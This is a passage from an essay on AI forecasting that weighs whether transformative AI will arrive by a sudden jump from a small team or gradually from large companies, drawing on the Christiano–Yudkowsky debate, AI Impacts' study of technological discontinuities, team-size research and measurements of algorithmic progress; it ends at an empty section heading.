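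Amazon is a poor example of sudden progress. Customers tend to go to the best shop, so a slightly worse rival can end up with almost nothing. The gap in market value between Amazon and its rivals is therefore weak evidence of how suddenly shopping improved. Flight is a better example, because a machine that can almost fly is not much use to anyone.

Christiano replies that the Flyer had to get much better before it mattered, and that aviation became an industry as aircraft improved. The small value of the first aircraft also helps explain why so few people were working on them. He thinks the whole disagreement is about whether AGI will resemble an "innovation" or an "industry". Innovations can be sudden, but they usually start small and become more like industries as they grow.

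He treats nuclear weapons as the most extreme case he finds plausible. But even the atomic bomb is a bad model for a small team. By his rough figures, the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, and the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. If AI turns out like the bomb, its most likely builder is somebody very rich.

Yudkowsky thinks industry would not have built and sold a weaker version of the decisive AI system first, partly because the economy is slow to accept new things. He expects this system to be a strange, powerful research prototype, far ahead of anything on sale. Its builders might be able to use the same method to make a true self-driving car, but regulators would take years to approve it, and the world would end before then. Christiano replied that if a world-ending system can come out of nowhere, products worth $100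 billion a year should sometimes do so too. Yudkowsky blamed regulation and bureaucracy for the absence of such products.

That explanation works for cars and medicine but less well for software, which companies can mostly sell without anyone's approval. Yudkowsky himself said that if he bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as an AI coding assistant. A method that had no noticeable commercial effect until the end would therefore also have to be bad at programming until then.

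Yudkowsky also answered that people overlook things even when a great deal of money is at stake. During the debate, financial markets were swinging over the troubles of the Chinese company Evergrande, which he had read about several weeks earlier. Far more people trade shares than build AI, and trading is easier to start. If traders could react that late, he saw no reason to trust AI companies to invest in every promising method in time. Christiano noted that the market as a whole had fallen only 1.5% over the weekend, after drifting down 2.5% in the two weeks before. Yudkowsky said he had meant the larger swings closer to Evergrande.

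Two months later he found a case within AI. A program called EfficientZero had learned Atari games with perhaps a quarter of the practice that earlier programs needed. Christiano was not very surprised, partly because DeepMind didn't seem to have put much effort into that problem. Yudkowsky answered that the approach that leads to AGI may also be one that few people have worked on since a prototype two years earlier. This is more persuasive than his point about Amazon, because an industry can attract trillions of dollars while very few people work on a particular problem within it.

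### Where a field ends

A critic in the online discussion of the debate turned this into a general objection. In Christiano's theory, big jumps happen in uncrowded fields, but whether a field counts as crowded depends on how it is defined. In the Wright brothers' time, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but quite a few were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. Similarly, if a small group built transformative AI with some new "Technology X", a defender of the theory could say afterwards that AI was crowded but Technology X was not. If every surprise can be explained this way, no surprise could count as evidence against the theory.

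Christiano answered by looking at the task people want done, whatever method they use. He would be surprised if a technology few people were working on rapidly overtook the best existing one at something people care a lot about, even something as broad as making money. He said this does happen but accounts for only a minority of progress, and that start-ups that made rapid, unpredictable technical progress were responsible for "a very small share", however one measured it. Asked later about algorithms, he guessed that roughly 10% of the improvement on problems people care about comes in big jumps and the rest fairly smoothly.

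This answers the complaint about boundaries, because anyone can name the task in advance. Before 2016, a forecaster could have asked how soon a program would beat the best human at Go without knowing which method would succeed. But a small share of progress can contain the one event that matters. A commenter compared Christiano's reasoning to that of a horse investor in the late 1800s, who could have said truthfully that new technologies rarely wipe out old ones. Christiano replied that cars displaced horses slowly, after a long line of bad cars. The commenter answered that those bad cars got little attention and did not hurt the horse trade until they improved and took over its business.

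Start-ups seem to be stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's side, since small companies do sometimes beat giants. Other participants replied that the failures have to be counted too. If start-ups as a group returned 100% while the rest of the economy returned 5%, large firms would clearly be missing something. If start-ups' average return is nearer 10%, the winners may just be the lucky ones in a risky business. The kind of product also matters. A handful of people can make a hit video game, but a start-up that wants to build self-driving cars needs billions of dollars for engineers and hardware. One participant still suspected that the first transformative AI would be more like a surprise hit from a tiny game studio, with one clever new trick.

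The two men came closest to agreement on how new ideas grow. Christiano thinks that a radically new technology usually starts out worse than the old one and takes work to catch up. In a small field, nobody notices the new technology until it overtakes the old one. In a big field, people usually invest heavily well before that point, as he thinks they did with solar power and digital computers. The critic granted that a small team with a promising result would soon attract enough money to stop being small. But he thought this might happen only a few years before the end, so forecasters could not see it far ahead. He also thought that the gap between an idea and a working product tends to be shorter in software, and that AI could become dangerous before it was polished enough to sell.

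### Simple ideas that came late

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes to Christiano that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. But he thinks such breakthroughs happen often enough to take seriously. His examples are wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, from science, Judea Pearl's framework for causal inference. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a long-standing million-dollar prize.

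These cases show that many intelligent people can miss a simple idea. They are weaker evidence about ideas that a rich industry is trying hard to find. Suitcase makers were not spending billions of dollars a year looking for a better suitcase. Bitcoin is the closest fit, because its inventor had no backing from a large organisation and the idea eventually became worth a trillion dollars. But it took years to grow, and the first version was not dangerous.

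Byrnes includes nuclear chain reactions in his list with some hesitation, since nobody could have produced one before physicists understood the nucleus. But he argues that this supports his case, because ignorance of something else may be holding up the next kind of AI in the same way. This seems right, and it also limits how much money can speed up progress. Ten times as many engineers in 1900 would not have built a reactor, though ten times as many physicists might have led to one sooner.

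He attacks the claim about profitable early versions more directly. He thinks the new kind of AI will probably not be on sale before it becomes superintelligent, and perhaps not even in regular use inside the laboratory. He expects LLMs to outperform it for most of its development, and he expects it to need so little computing power that its makers will have no urgent need for revenue. Once it starts to work, any engineer who spends a week turning it into a product could spend that week making it much better. Developers would therefore keep improving it instead of selling it, and Christiano's investors would have no slightly worse version to buy.

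A small group's chance of getting there first depends on a very short period between useful and superintelligent AI. If the system stayed at a useful level for five years, somebody would sell it. Christiano's side can argue that it would stay there, because developers could use speed, size and copying early on to make up for a poor algorithm, and so get useful work out of it long before it matched a brain. Byrnes replies that progress can't be slow if every source of improvement is quick and easy, so he challenges his critics to name a bottleneck.

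### Who would scale it up

Greenblatt thinks an early version of the algorithm would waste computation, which matters even more for who wins than for how long the rise takes. A small team and a large company could have the same wasteful algorithm, but only the company could afford to run it at a useful level. Greenblatt thinks the giant data centres built for LLMs would let developers scale it up quickly at first, but then they might have to wait for more chips. He also expects them to combine the new method with LLMs, and the big laboratories have the best ones.

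He uses Go to estimate how much more computation an AI would need to go from the level of a skilled player to far beyond the best human. He estimates that ten times as much computation raised AlphaZero, a later program in the AlphaGo line, by two to four standard deviations, a measure of how widely human players differ in skill. At that rate, the whole gain would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation. In practice he expects slower gains once AI matches top humans, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. If that slower rate applied from the start, the whole gain would take nearly 40,000 times as much. A large company could achieve much of it by buying chips, while a small team would have to find a better algorithm.

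Byrnes thinks this gets the requirements badly wrong. If one gaming chip is enough to train a human-level system, he thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it once they knew how. This sounds less strange given one commenter's estimate that roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 by 2030. Many university departments could afford that. But large companies would still have an advantage, because $2 billion would pay for 10,000 such training runs at 2025 prices, each testing a different variation of the method.

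Small teams would still win if the large companies noticed too late. Byrnes believes that progress towards the new paradigm depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish what they find. The companies can read those papers, although they may ignore them while LLMs are doing well. Byrnes expects the rise to superintelligence to take at most two years. Two years would be long enough for a company to see an impressive result, hire some of the people involved and repeat the work on a much larger scale. But if a single training run went all the way to superintelligence, as Byrnes thinks possible, nobody else would have time to respond.

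Byrnes's own comparison with Go suggests that a large laboratory would get there first. He likens LLMs to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors, though he offers this only as an imperfect analogy. Greenblatt observes that if the comparison holds, LLMs will already do a substantial part of human work when the new method arrives. The new method will then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using vast computing resources.

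One could therefore accept everything Byrnes says about the cortex and still expect a large company to build the first superintelligence. A university group might publish the missing algorithm with a demonstration that impresses a few specialists. A company could then run it on a thousand times as many chips, train it on all the data it had collected for its LLMs, and be far ahead within months. The public would see a sudden jump that came from the small group's one simple idea, but the company would have built the superintelligence.

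Even someone who thinks intelligence has many parts can expect a single team to get far ahead. Yudkowsky describes AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, this way. In his account, it shocked specialists by combining many techniques, most of which probably had precedents somewhere in AI, and he thinks only DeepMind knew how to put such a complicated system together. If most of the parts of general intelligence are already public, a team with that rare skill could beat much larger rivals without a single big discovery. But DeepMind was well funded, so the example is better evidence that a skilled team can beat larger ones than that a team can succeed without money.

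## What the history of technology shows about jumps and about who makes them

In the 2021 debate, Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, cars, trains and solar panels, and thought Yudkowsky expected it to develop like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that the Wright brothers' Flyer was just as good an example. The history of technology contains plenty of smooth curves and a few startling jumps, so either side can keep finding examples. A few researchers have tried counting cases instead.

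### How often technologies jump

The most thorough count of technological jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020). It covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of transatlantic messages.

The researchers started with inventions that somebody suspected of causing a jump, such as the cotton gin, and offered a bounty for further suggestions, so these trends are not a random sample. For each invention they looked for a measure with usable historical data, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. They then decided whether past progress looked linear or exponential, extended the line, and calculated how many years early each new data point had arrived. In their example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate that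 gain would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years.

A short or noisy trend can produce huge numbers by accident, so the researchers also judged by eye whether each jump clearly broke from the earlier trend. They called those that did "robust".

Of the 38 trends, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years and 15 contained one of at least 100 years. Twelve trends (32%) had a robust jump of at least 100 years. All of these robust jumps were caused by ten events, among them the first large Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the atomic bomb.

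Because AI Impacts went looking for jumps, it treats these figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Even so, the project's lead author, Katja Grace, writes in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that large jumps now seem more common to her than before, though still not very common. When the group wrote its older page on AGI, which argues from an "extremely low base rate", it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years, while the finished study found 88.

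The implications for AGI depend on whether jumps are measured against time or against progress. On average, each trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, which makes the chance of one in any given 20 years about 2%. But that average weights every century equally, however much progress it had. About 14% of total progress came in large, robust jumps. An estimate of the chance that AI will reach a particular level by a jump should start closer to 14% than to 2%, and then go lower because AI Impacts chose trends that looked jumpy.

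The jumps are also concentrated in trends that measure what AI Impacts calls product features, which are qualities that are good to have but not the point of the product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The Paris Gun of the First World War is typical. It fired shells about 25 miles into the air when the previous record was around one mile, but it was inaccurate, carried a small payload, and was meant to frighten Parisians. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time and that nobody had thought it worth building. This fits Christiano's view that big jumps happen where few people are trying, but doesn't confirm it, because nobody has measured how much effort went into each trend. Grace lists that as an open question.

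Jumps often also come with a lasting change in the pace of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. After a jump in 1987 equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes of pace a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress right afterward.

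### The atomic bomb and penicillin

Nuclear weapons are the clearest jump in the collection. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven doublings, so by this rough calculation they arrived more than 5,000 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts estimates about 7,000 years.

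Grace offers some possible reasons. Physicists had only just discovered fission, which releases far more energy from a given weight than any chemical reaction. By the time they understood that a bomb was possible, it was already well worth a huge effort. The Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A bomb, like Fermi's reactor, also does very little with less than a critical mass of material.

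Byrnes's forecast for AI shares some of these features. He expects people to understand the key method late, and he expects it to do little until all its parts are in place. But he expects it to need hardly any money, unlike the bomb.

Neither deaths from syphilis nor cases of it show a jump of even ten years from penicillin, though the drug looks like an equally good candidate. AI Impacts chose syphilis as the test because it was one of penicillin's most important early uses. American deaths from the disease did fall steeply around the time the drug arrived, but the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have been using it widely.

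The drug used before penicillin worked about as well in patients who took it, but it was so unpleasant that fewer people finished the treatment. Penicillin may therefore have caused a jump in some broader measure that includes how unpleasant treatment is. Grace's team doubted this, though without good figures. Treatment was already improving so fast that penicillin hardly stands out. The older drug had been nicknamed the "magic bullet", and in the decades before penicillin, doctors had also moved away from mercury and started deliberately infecting some patients with malaria as a treatment.

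If people can be this wrong about what was revolutionary, their memories of sudden breakthroughs are poor evidence that jumps are common. It is also possible to undercount jumps, since a study like this one would miss a jump in anything nobody recorded.

### The choice of measure

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, shows how much the size of a jump can depend on what one measures. For a 140-character message, the cable represented more than 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, because the alternative was a ship that took over a week. But the cable needed 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so the ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Similarly, the atomic bomb was a huge jump in explosive power for its weight, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that it made explosive power cheaper.

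The choice of trend line matters as well. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, it was around 400 years early. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that shot up towards infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. (The curve did not hold, and it took some forty years for anyone to build a bigger ship.)

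AI could present both problems at once. A new method might improve learning from few examples by as much as a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, yet produce no jump in useful work per dollar. Each side could then cite the measure that supported its view.

The count also leaves out measures that start from zero, like the number of scooters, and some people expect AGI to be such a case. AI Impacts answers that an important new technology would also cause a jump in some broader measure, and the aeroplane is a good test of that claim.

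### The Wright brothers and the steam engine

The study's record of flight speeds starts with the Wright Flyer in 1903, so the Flyer cannot count as a jump. From then until 1976, the record contains only one jump of more than ten years' progress, made by a British jet in 1956.

The aeroplane did affect a broader measure, the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but not until 1919. According to Grace, the Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909. It would have been about six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the ocean, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. For 16 years planes became faster and flew further without affecting the Atlantic record. Then one plane had the range to cross nonstop, and it did so at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, a jump of roughly 350 years.

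Both sides of the 2021 debate can use this example. Anyone who watched the range and speed of aircraft rise could have seen the Atlantic jump coming, as Christiano would expect, but someone who followed only the Atlantic record would have had no warning. Yudkowsky worries that the things people track in AI, such as revenue, are like the Atlantic record.

The Wright brothers are better evidence on the small-group question. A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, one of the later exchanges in the debate, says they saw what most of their rivals missed, that the hard part would be learning to fly and that anyone who learned on a first real flight would probably die on landing. So they tethered a machine with no engine and flew it like a kite until they knew how to control it. More money would not obviously have produced that idea. The commenter also says they then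 wasted their lead on patent lawsuits, so the two of them made the discovery but could not keep control of what followed.

One reader compared Yudkowsky's idea of AGI to a locomotive without its pistons. It can't run, though people can push it at walking pace. Once somebody fits the pistons, it accelerates to full speed without ever settling at 20 kilometres an hour. Another reader replied that real steam engines had no such moment, because the first ones were inefficient pumps that took decades of improvement before they could move their own weight.

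The historical point is correct, and engineers did build and sell the weak versions. The defence of Yudkowsky's side was that a first version is always worse than later ones, as the first atomic bombs were, but that its effect on the world depends on the technology.

The commenter who wrote about the Wrights thinks steam started so low and the bomb so high because the steam engine came before its theory and the bomb came after. Thomas Savery built the first commercial steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out how efficient such an engine could be, so early builders had to work by trial and error. The bomb's designers had the physics in advance and could calculate that the effort was worth making and roughly how large the result would be. But the commenter goes too far in calling the first bombs close to physically optimal, since under 2% of the uranium in the Hiroshima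 bomb underwent fission.

On this account, LLMs are like steam engines, because engineers improved them by trial and error and nobody has a theory that predicts how good they could be. Byrnes's scenario would look more like the atomic bomb if somebody worked out what the cortex does and then built it, but more like the steam engine if people got only part of it right and had to tinker.

### What a base rate can say about AGI

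Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the bias in AI Impacts' selection by taking 50 technologies that he thought were a fairly random sample. *A prior for technological discontinuities* finds a plausible big jump in 12, or 24%. He rated aviation "big" and the steam engine only a "maybe", of medium size. He also suggested that perhaps a third of the 12 would pass a check as strict as AI Impacts', which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%.

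Some of the 12 look doubtful. One is the modern transistor, but early examples were slower and less reliable than the type they eventually replaced, and computing power per dollar kept improving at almost the same rate when they appeared. More importantly, another commenter objected that Sempere's 24% is the chance of a big jump at some point in a technology's whole history, while the debate is about a jump at one particular point, when AI becomes AGI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in the exchange, accepted 24% for the first and put the second well below 5%, leaving aside the chance that his whole way of thinking was wrong.

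Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubted that such figures were very useful. He argued that someone estimating the effect of the first bomb able to destroy a city should study the physics of bombs and spend little or no time on the first telescope. Shah answered that the physics did give people a reason to expect something unusual, because fission was entirely new, but he saw no equivalent in AI. He suspected that Yudkowsky's equivalent was a belief that general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what neural networks do.

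That seems to me the right place to locate the disagreement, and it leads back to the size question.

The record of other technologies suggests that a sudden jump in AI is possible but unlikely. People who think one simple idea separates LLMs from general intelligence have a specific reason to set that record aside, but everyone else has no better starting point. Neither of the two AI trends in AI Impacts' study, chess and image recognition, had a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate, though two trends are too few to settle much.

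### Do small teams make more breakthroughs?

For several years the best-known evidence in favour of small groups came from the study of science. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They looked at what later authors cite to separate work that opens a new direction from work that develops an existing one.

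Suppose a paper builds on some earlier work. If later authors cite the paper alone, it has displaced its predecessors. If they cite it together with its predecessors, it has added to them. The disruption index turns this into a number:

D = (papers citing only the new work − papers citing both) ÷ (papers citing only the new work + papers citing both + papers citing only its predecessors)

The index runs from −1, for work that purely develops, to 1, for work that purely disrupts. As teams grew from one member to 50, the average disruption score fell by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Single authors were 72% more likely than average to write a paper in the most disruptive 5%. Teams of ten were 72% less likely than average to do so, but 50% more likely to write a highly cited paper. The pattern held in most fields, but engineering and computer science were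 consistent exceptions. Researchers in those two fields publish mainly at conferences and the database covered only journals, so even the original study provides little evidence about the field that includes AI.

The index is also flawed because a long reference list lowers a paper's score, however original the paper is. The more references a paper has, the more likely later authors are to cite at least one of them. Large teams write longer reference lists. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, illustrate the problem with two famous papers. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA had two authors and six references, while the 2001 paper on the human genome had more than 200 authors and 452 references. In an analysis of 7.8 million articles that allowed for such differences, they found that team size had a very small effect, which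 favoured larger teams from eight authors upwards.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, pointing out that Petersen's team counted only citations from the first five years. Small teams' work often takes longer to find readers. When Lin and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis over longer periods, the advantage of small teams reappeared at about ten years.

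Most recently, Huang and Xie (2026) analysed some 47 million papers in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* and found the opposite. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as short as those of single authors, then recalculated the index. Larger teams now scored higher, whether the researchers counted citations over two years, thirty years or without limit, so the choice of period cannot explain the result. Papers behind Nobel Prizes also had more authors, with an average of 6.45 against 2.22 for comparable papers from the same field and decade.

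Their second piece of evidence is weaker. Huang and Xie propose a new index that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. On this measure, disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index is also far better than the old one at picking out prize-winning papers, which they take as a sign that it works. But papers also score higher simply for being widely cited. If 10% of the papers citing a paper also cite a certain reference, and both the paper and the reference have 1,000 citations, the paper scores 0.42 against that reference. A paper with ten citations and the same 10% overlap scores 0.008 against the same reference. Prize-winning papers have many citations, and papers by larger teams do too on average, so the index may partly measure fame.

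Huang and Xie do not claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive. Large teams may just have more money or choose different topics. Still, the 2019 result about small teams is no longer an established fact.

We can learn little about a race to AGI from any of this research. Nearly all the teams in these studies had ten members or fewer, and the largest size category in Huang and Xie's analysis is "ten or more". A nine-person start-up and a company with thousands of staff could both publish papers with nine authors. The number of authors also doesn't show how much computing power they had.

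### Who made AI's own breakthroughs

AI's recent history offers a more direct comparison, but only a few cases. The figures below come mainly from the papers and technical reports that introduced each system.

| System | Year | People named | Computing for the main training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3 | 2 gaming cards for five to six days |
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 | 8 data-centre chips for three and a half days |
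| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 290 | More than $100 million, according to OpenAI's chief executive |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | About 200 | 2,048 data-centre chips for about two months, or $5.6 million |

AlexNet, a neural network that labels photographs, comes closest to what Byrnes has in mind. Three researchers at the University of Toronto entered it in a public contest, where its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the nearest rival. This result led much of the field to switch to neural networks. Yet Grace found that it was only a few years ahead of the contest's earlier trend, which covered just two years. Google bought the three researchers' company within months.

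The transformer is the design behind today's LLMs, and it made training considerably more efficient. Its eight inventors worked at Google, but they used so little computing power by present standards that a university could have afforded the experiment. The first version was a better translation program, and turning it into something like GPT-4 took other people six years and vastly more money. The number of people involved also grew, from six authors on OpenAI's GPT-2 paper in 2019 to 31 on its GPT-3 paper in 2020.

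Ten months before GPT-4 came out, one participant in an online argument about the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate guessed that he and eight other capable people could build a cutting-edge system in a year or two. A reader later counted about 290 names on OpenAI's list of GPT-4 contributors. The participant agreed that this was evidence against his view, though he still expected small groups to stay within about a year of the leaders.

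DeepSeek-V3 supports him less than it first seemed to. A Chinese laboratory that few people outside the field had heard of matched some of the best American models at a startlingly low reported cost of $5.6 million. But that sum covers only the final training run and leaves out the earlier research and experiments. A team of about 200 with thousands of chips is also small only compared with Google, and DeepSeek caught up with the leaders rather than overtaking them.

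Some much smaller efforts in 2025 had striking results on narrow tasks. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, published by the Singapore start-up Sapient Intelligence, describes a network with 27 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than an LLM has. After training on about 1,000 examples, the network solved 40% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, working alone at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, then simplified the approach. In *Less is More* (2025), she reports solving 45% with only 7 million parameters, a higher score than several well-known LLMs of the time. Harmonic, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the same score as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

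Small groups can evidently still find ideas that large companies have missed. But the puzzle-solving networks could only solve puzzles, and the large companies' general models have since far exceeded their scores. In every case so far, turning a clever result into a widely capable system has taken a large organisation. Byrnes would answer that all these systems belong to the current paradigm or close to it, and that the next paradigm he expects will not need such scaling up. There is no example of this so far, but that does not prove him wrong.

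### One mathematician, ten thousand agents

Two results from the autumn of 2026 make it harder to say what counts as a small group. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day.

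Byrnes cited this problem in 2025 as still open despite a million-dollar prize. Now that it has been proved, it no longer works as his example of an unsolved problem, but people did fail to solve it for 167 years, so that part of his argument stands. Missing ideas are now likely to be found sooner. If AI can help find a proof that mathematicians failed to find for that long, it may also help find a learning method that AI researchers have missed, and the companies with the best models will be well placed to look for it.

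That inference has limits. A computer can check with certainty whether a proof is correct, but researchers have to build and train a new learning method to judge it, and a nearly right version may look like a failure. We also can't tell from the proof whether the missing idea was simple, as Byrnes thinks the missing idea in AI is. The number of lines is little help, because a version of 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, appeared within five days, according to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

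This discovery took about as few people as possible, but Alpöge was working with an AI that took a very large company years to build. His success is no evidence that a small team with modest resources could beat the industry without the industry's own tools. It does suggest that a few people with such tools can now do what once seemed to need a whole field. If so, who gets there first may depend on who has access to the best models.

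OpenAI's result looks like the opposite case. In September the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries another million-dollar prize. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they did roughly 100 years of continuous work. The proof shows that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

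The credit is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, had been working on the problem with Alpöge, and says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and if it is right, its agents didn't need the pair's help. If Buckmaster is right, two people had the idea and a large company reached the result first by using far more computation, which is what Greenblatt expects to happen with a new AI paradigm.

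On the day the Riemann proof came out, the two mathematicians also released a proof that the fluid equations can blow up with no outside force, as Terence Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. This is a stronger result than OpenAI's. The two had also relied heavily on AI, so it was not simply a win for two people over 10,000 agents.

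## What measurements of algorithmic progress show

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in AI by how much computation it takes to train a system to a fixed standard. When that amount falls, somebody has found a way to get the same performance from fewer arithmetic operations. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. Gains like this fit Hanson's picture of innovation if they come from hundreds of small improvements, but if one or two ideas supply most of them, AI progress is lumpier than its smooth curves make it look.

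### How researchers estimate the gains

Anson Ho describes two common ways to measure algorithmic progress in a 2026 review for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. One is to pick a level of ability, find the models that have reached it, and see how quickly the training computation falls from the earliest to the latest. The other is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Both require data on how much computation was used to train each model, how capable it is and when it came out. These data are scarce because developers often keep the computation figures secret and most tests become too easy within a few years.

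Estimates of algorithmic progress based on too little data can be absurd. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after a rival company released Grok 4. The two models performed about equally well, but GPT-5 used roughly a fifth as much computation in training. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who fitted a model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, for a total gain of roughly 22,000-fold. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would have given a gain of about 32-fold in a decade. Many forecasters took the figure to mean that people keep finding new ideas steadily and very fast.

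Ho now sees serious problems with it. The model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the estimate.

### Taking a language model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers with later improvements removed and measured how much more computation the models then needed to reach the same loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

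They tested five kinds of change:

- the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input
- the method of keeping numbers inside the network within a stable range
- the way the model keeps track of word order
- the schedule for making smaller adjustments as training goes on
- the optimizer, which is the rule for making those adjustments

Most of these changes saved less than a factor of two, and the choice among common schedules made almost no difference. Including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, the separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold. The changes together gave only 7.9-fold because their savings overlapped.

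They then combined their results with other researchers' estimates for changes they had not tested. These were about twofold for "mixture of experts" (a design in which each piece of text uses only part of the network), threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into pieces. The total gain was 76-fold, 290 times too small to explain the earlier estimate.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from the size of the training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's lead grew with the amount of computation. To reach a fairly easy standard, it needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times less. The results fit this formula closely:

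loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the computation used in training, and A is a constant for each design. The 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The exponent α sets how quickly the loss above 1.9 falls as computation grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times as much computation removes about 19% of the loss above 1.9 for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM. That small difference compounds with every further tenfold increase. An early transformer without the later refinements had an exponent of 0.089, so the refinements hardly changed the exponent.

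The other large change was a correction to a rule about model size. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues published a rule for dividing extra computation between a bigger model and more training data. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times as much computation would train a model about 29 times as big on only 3.5 times as much data. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that it was better to increase both equally, in this case by a factor of ten each. This is called Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained. The earlier rule wasted little computation in small training runs but more in large ones.

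Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to the budgets of 2023 and account for a 3,360-fold gain over the same period as Ho's estimate. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, the corrected rule 3.7, and everything else 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, the transformer accounts for 72% of the progress and the corrected rule for about 16%.

These figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. The 2023 compute budgets were at least 10,000 times larger than anything the team tested. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25%, while keeping the curves matched to the experiments at one point, can move the total from 3,360-fold to as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning to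 tune large transformers but have done little of this for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. However, the two large changes accounted for most of the measured progress in every variation the team tried.

The real share of such changes could be even larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two other studies of mixture of experts, which Gundlach's team treated as a fixed twofold gain. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ in size, but in both studies the gain grows with computation.

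### One idea that looks like years of progress

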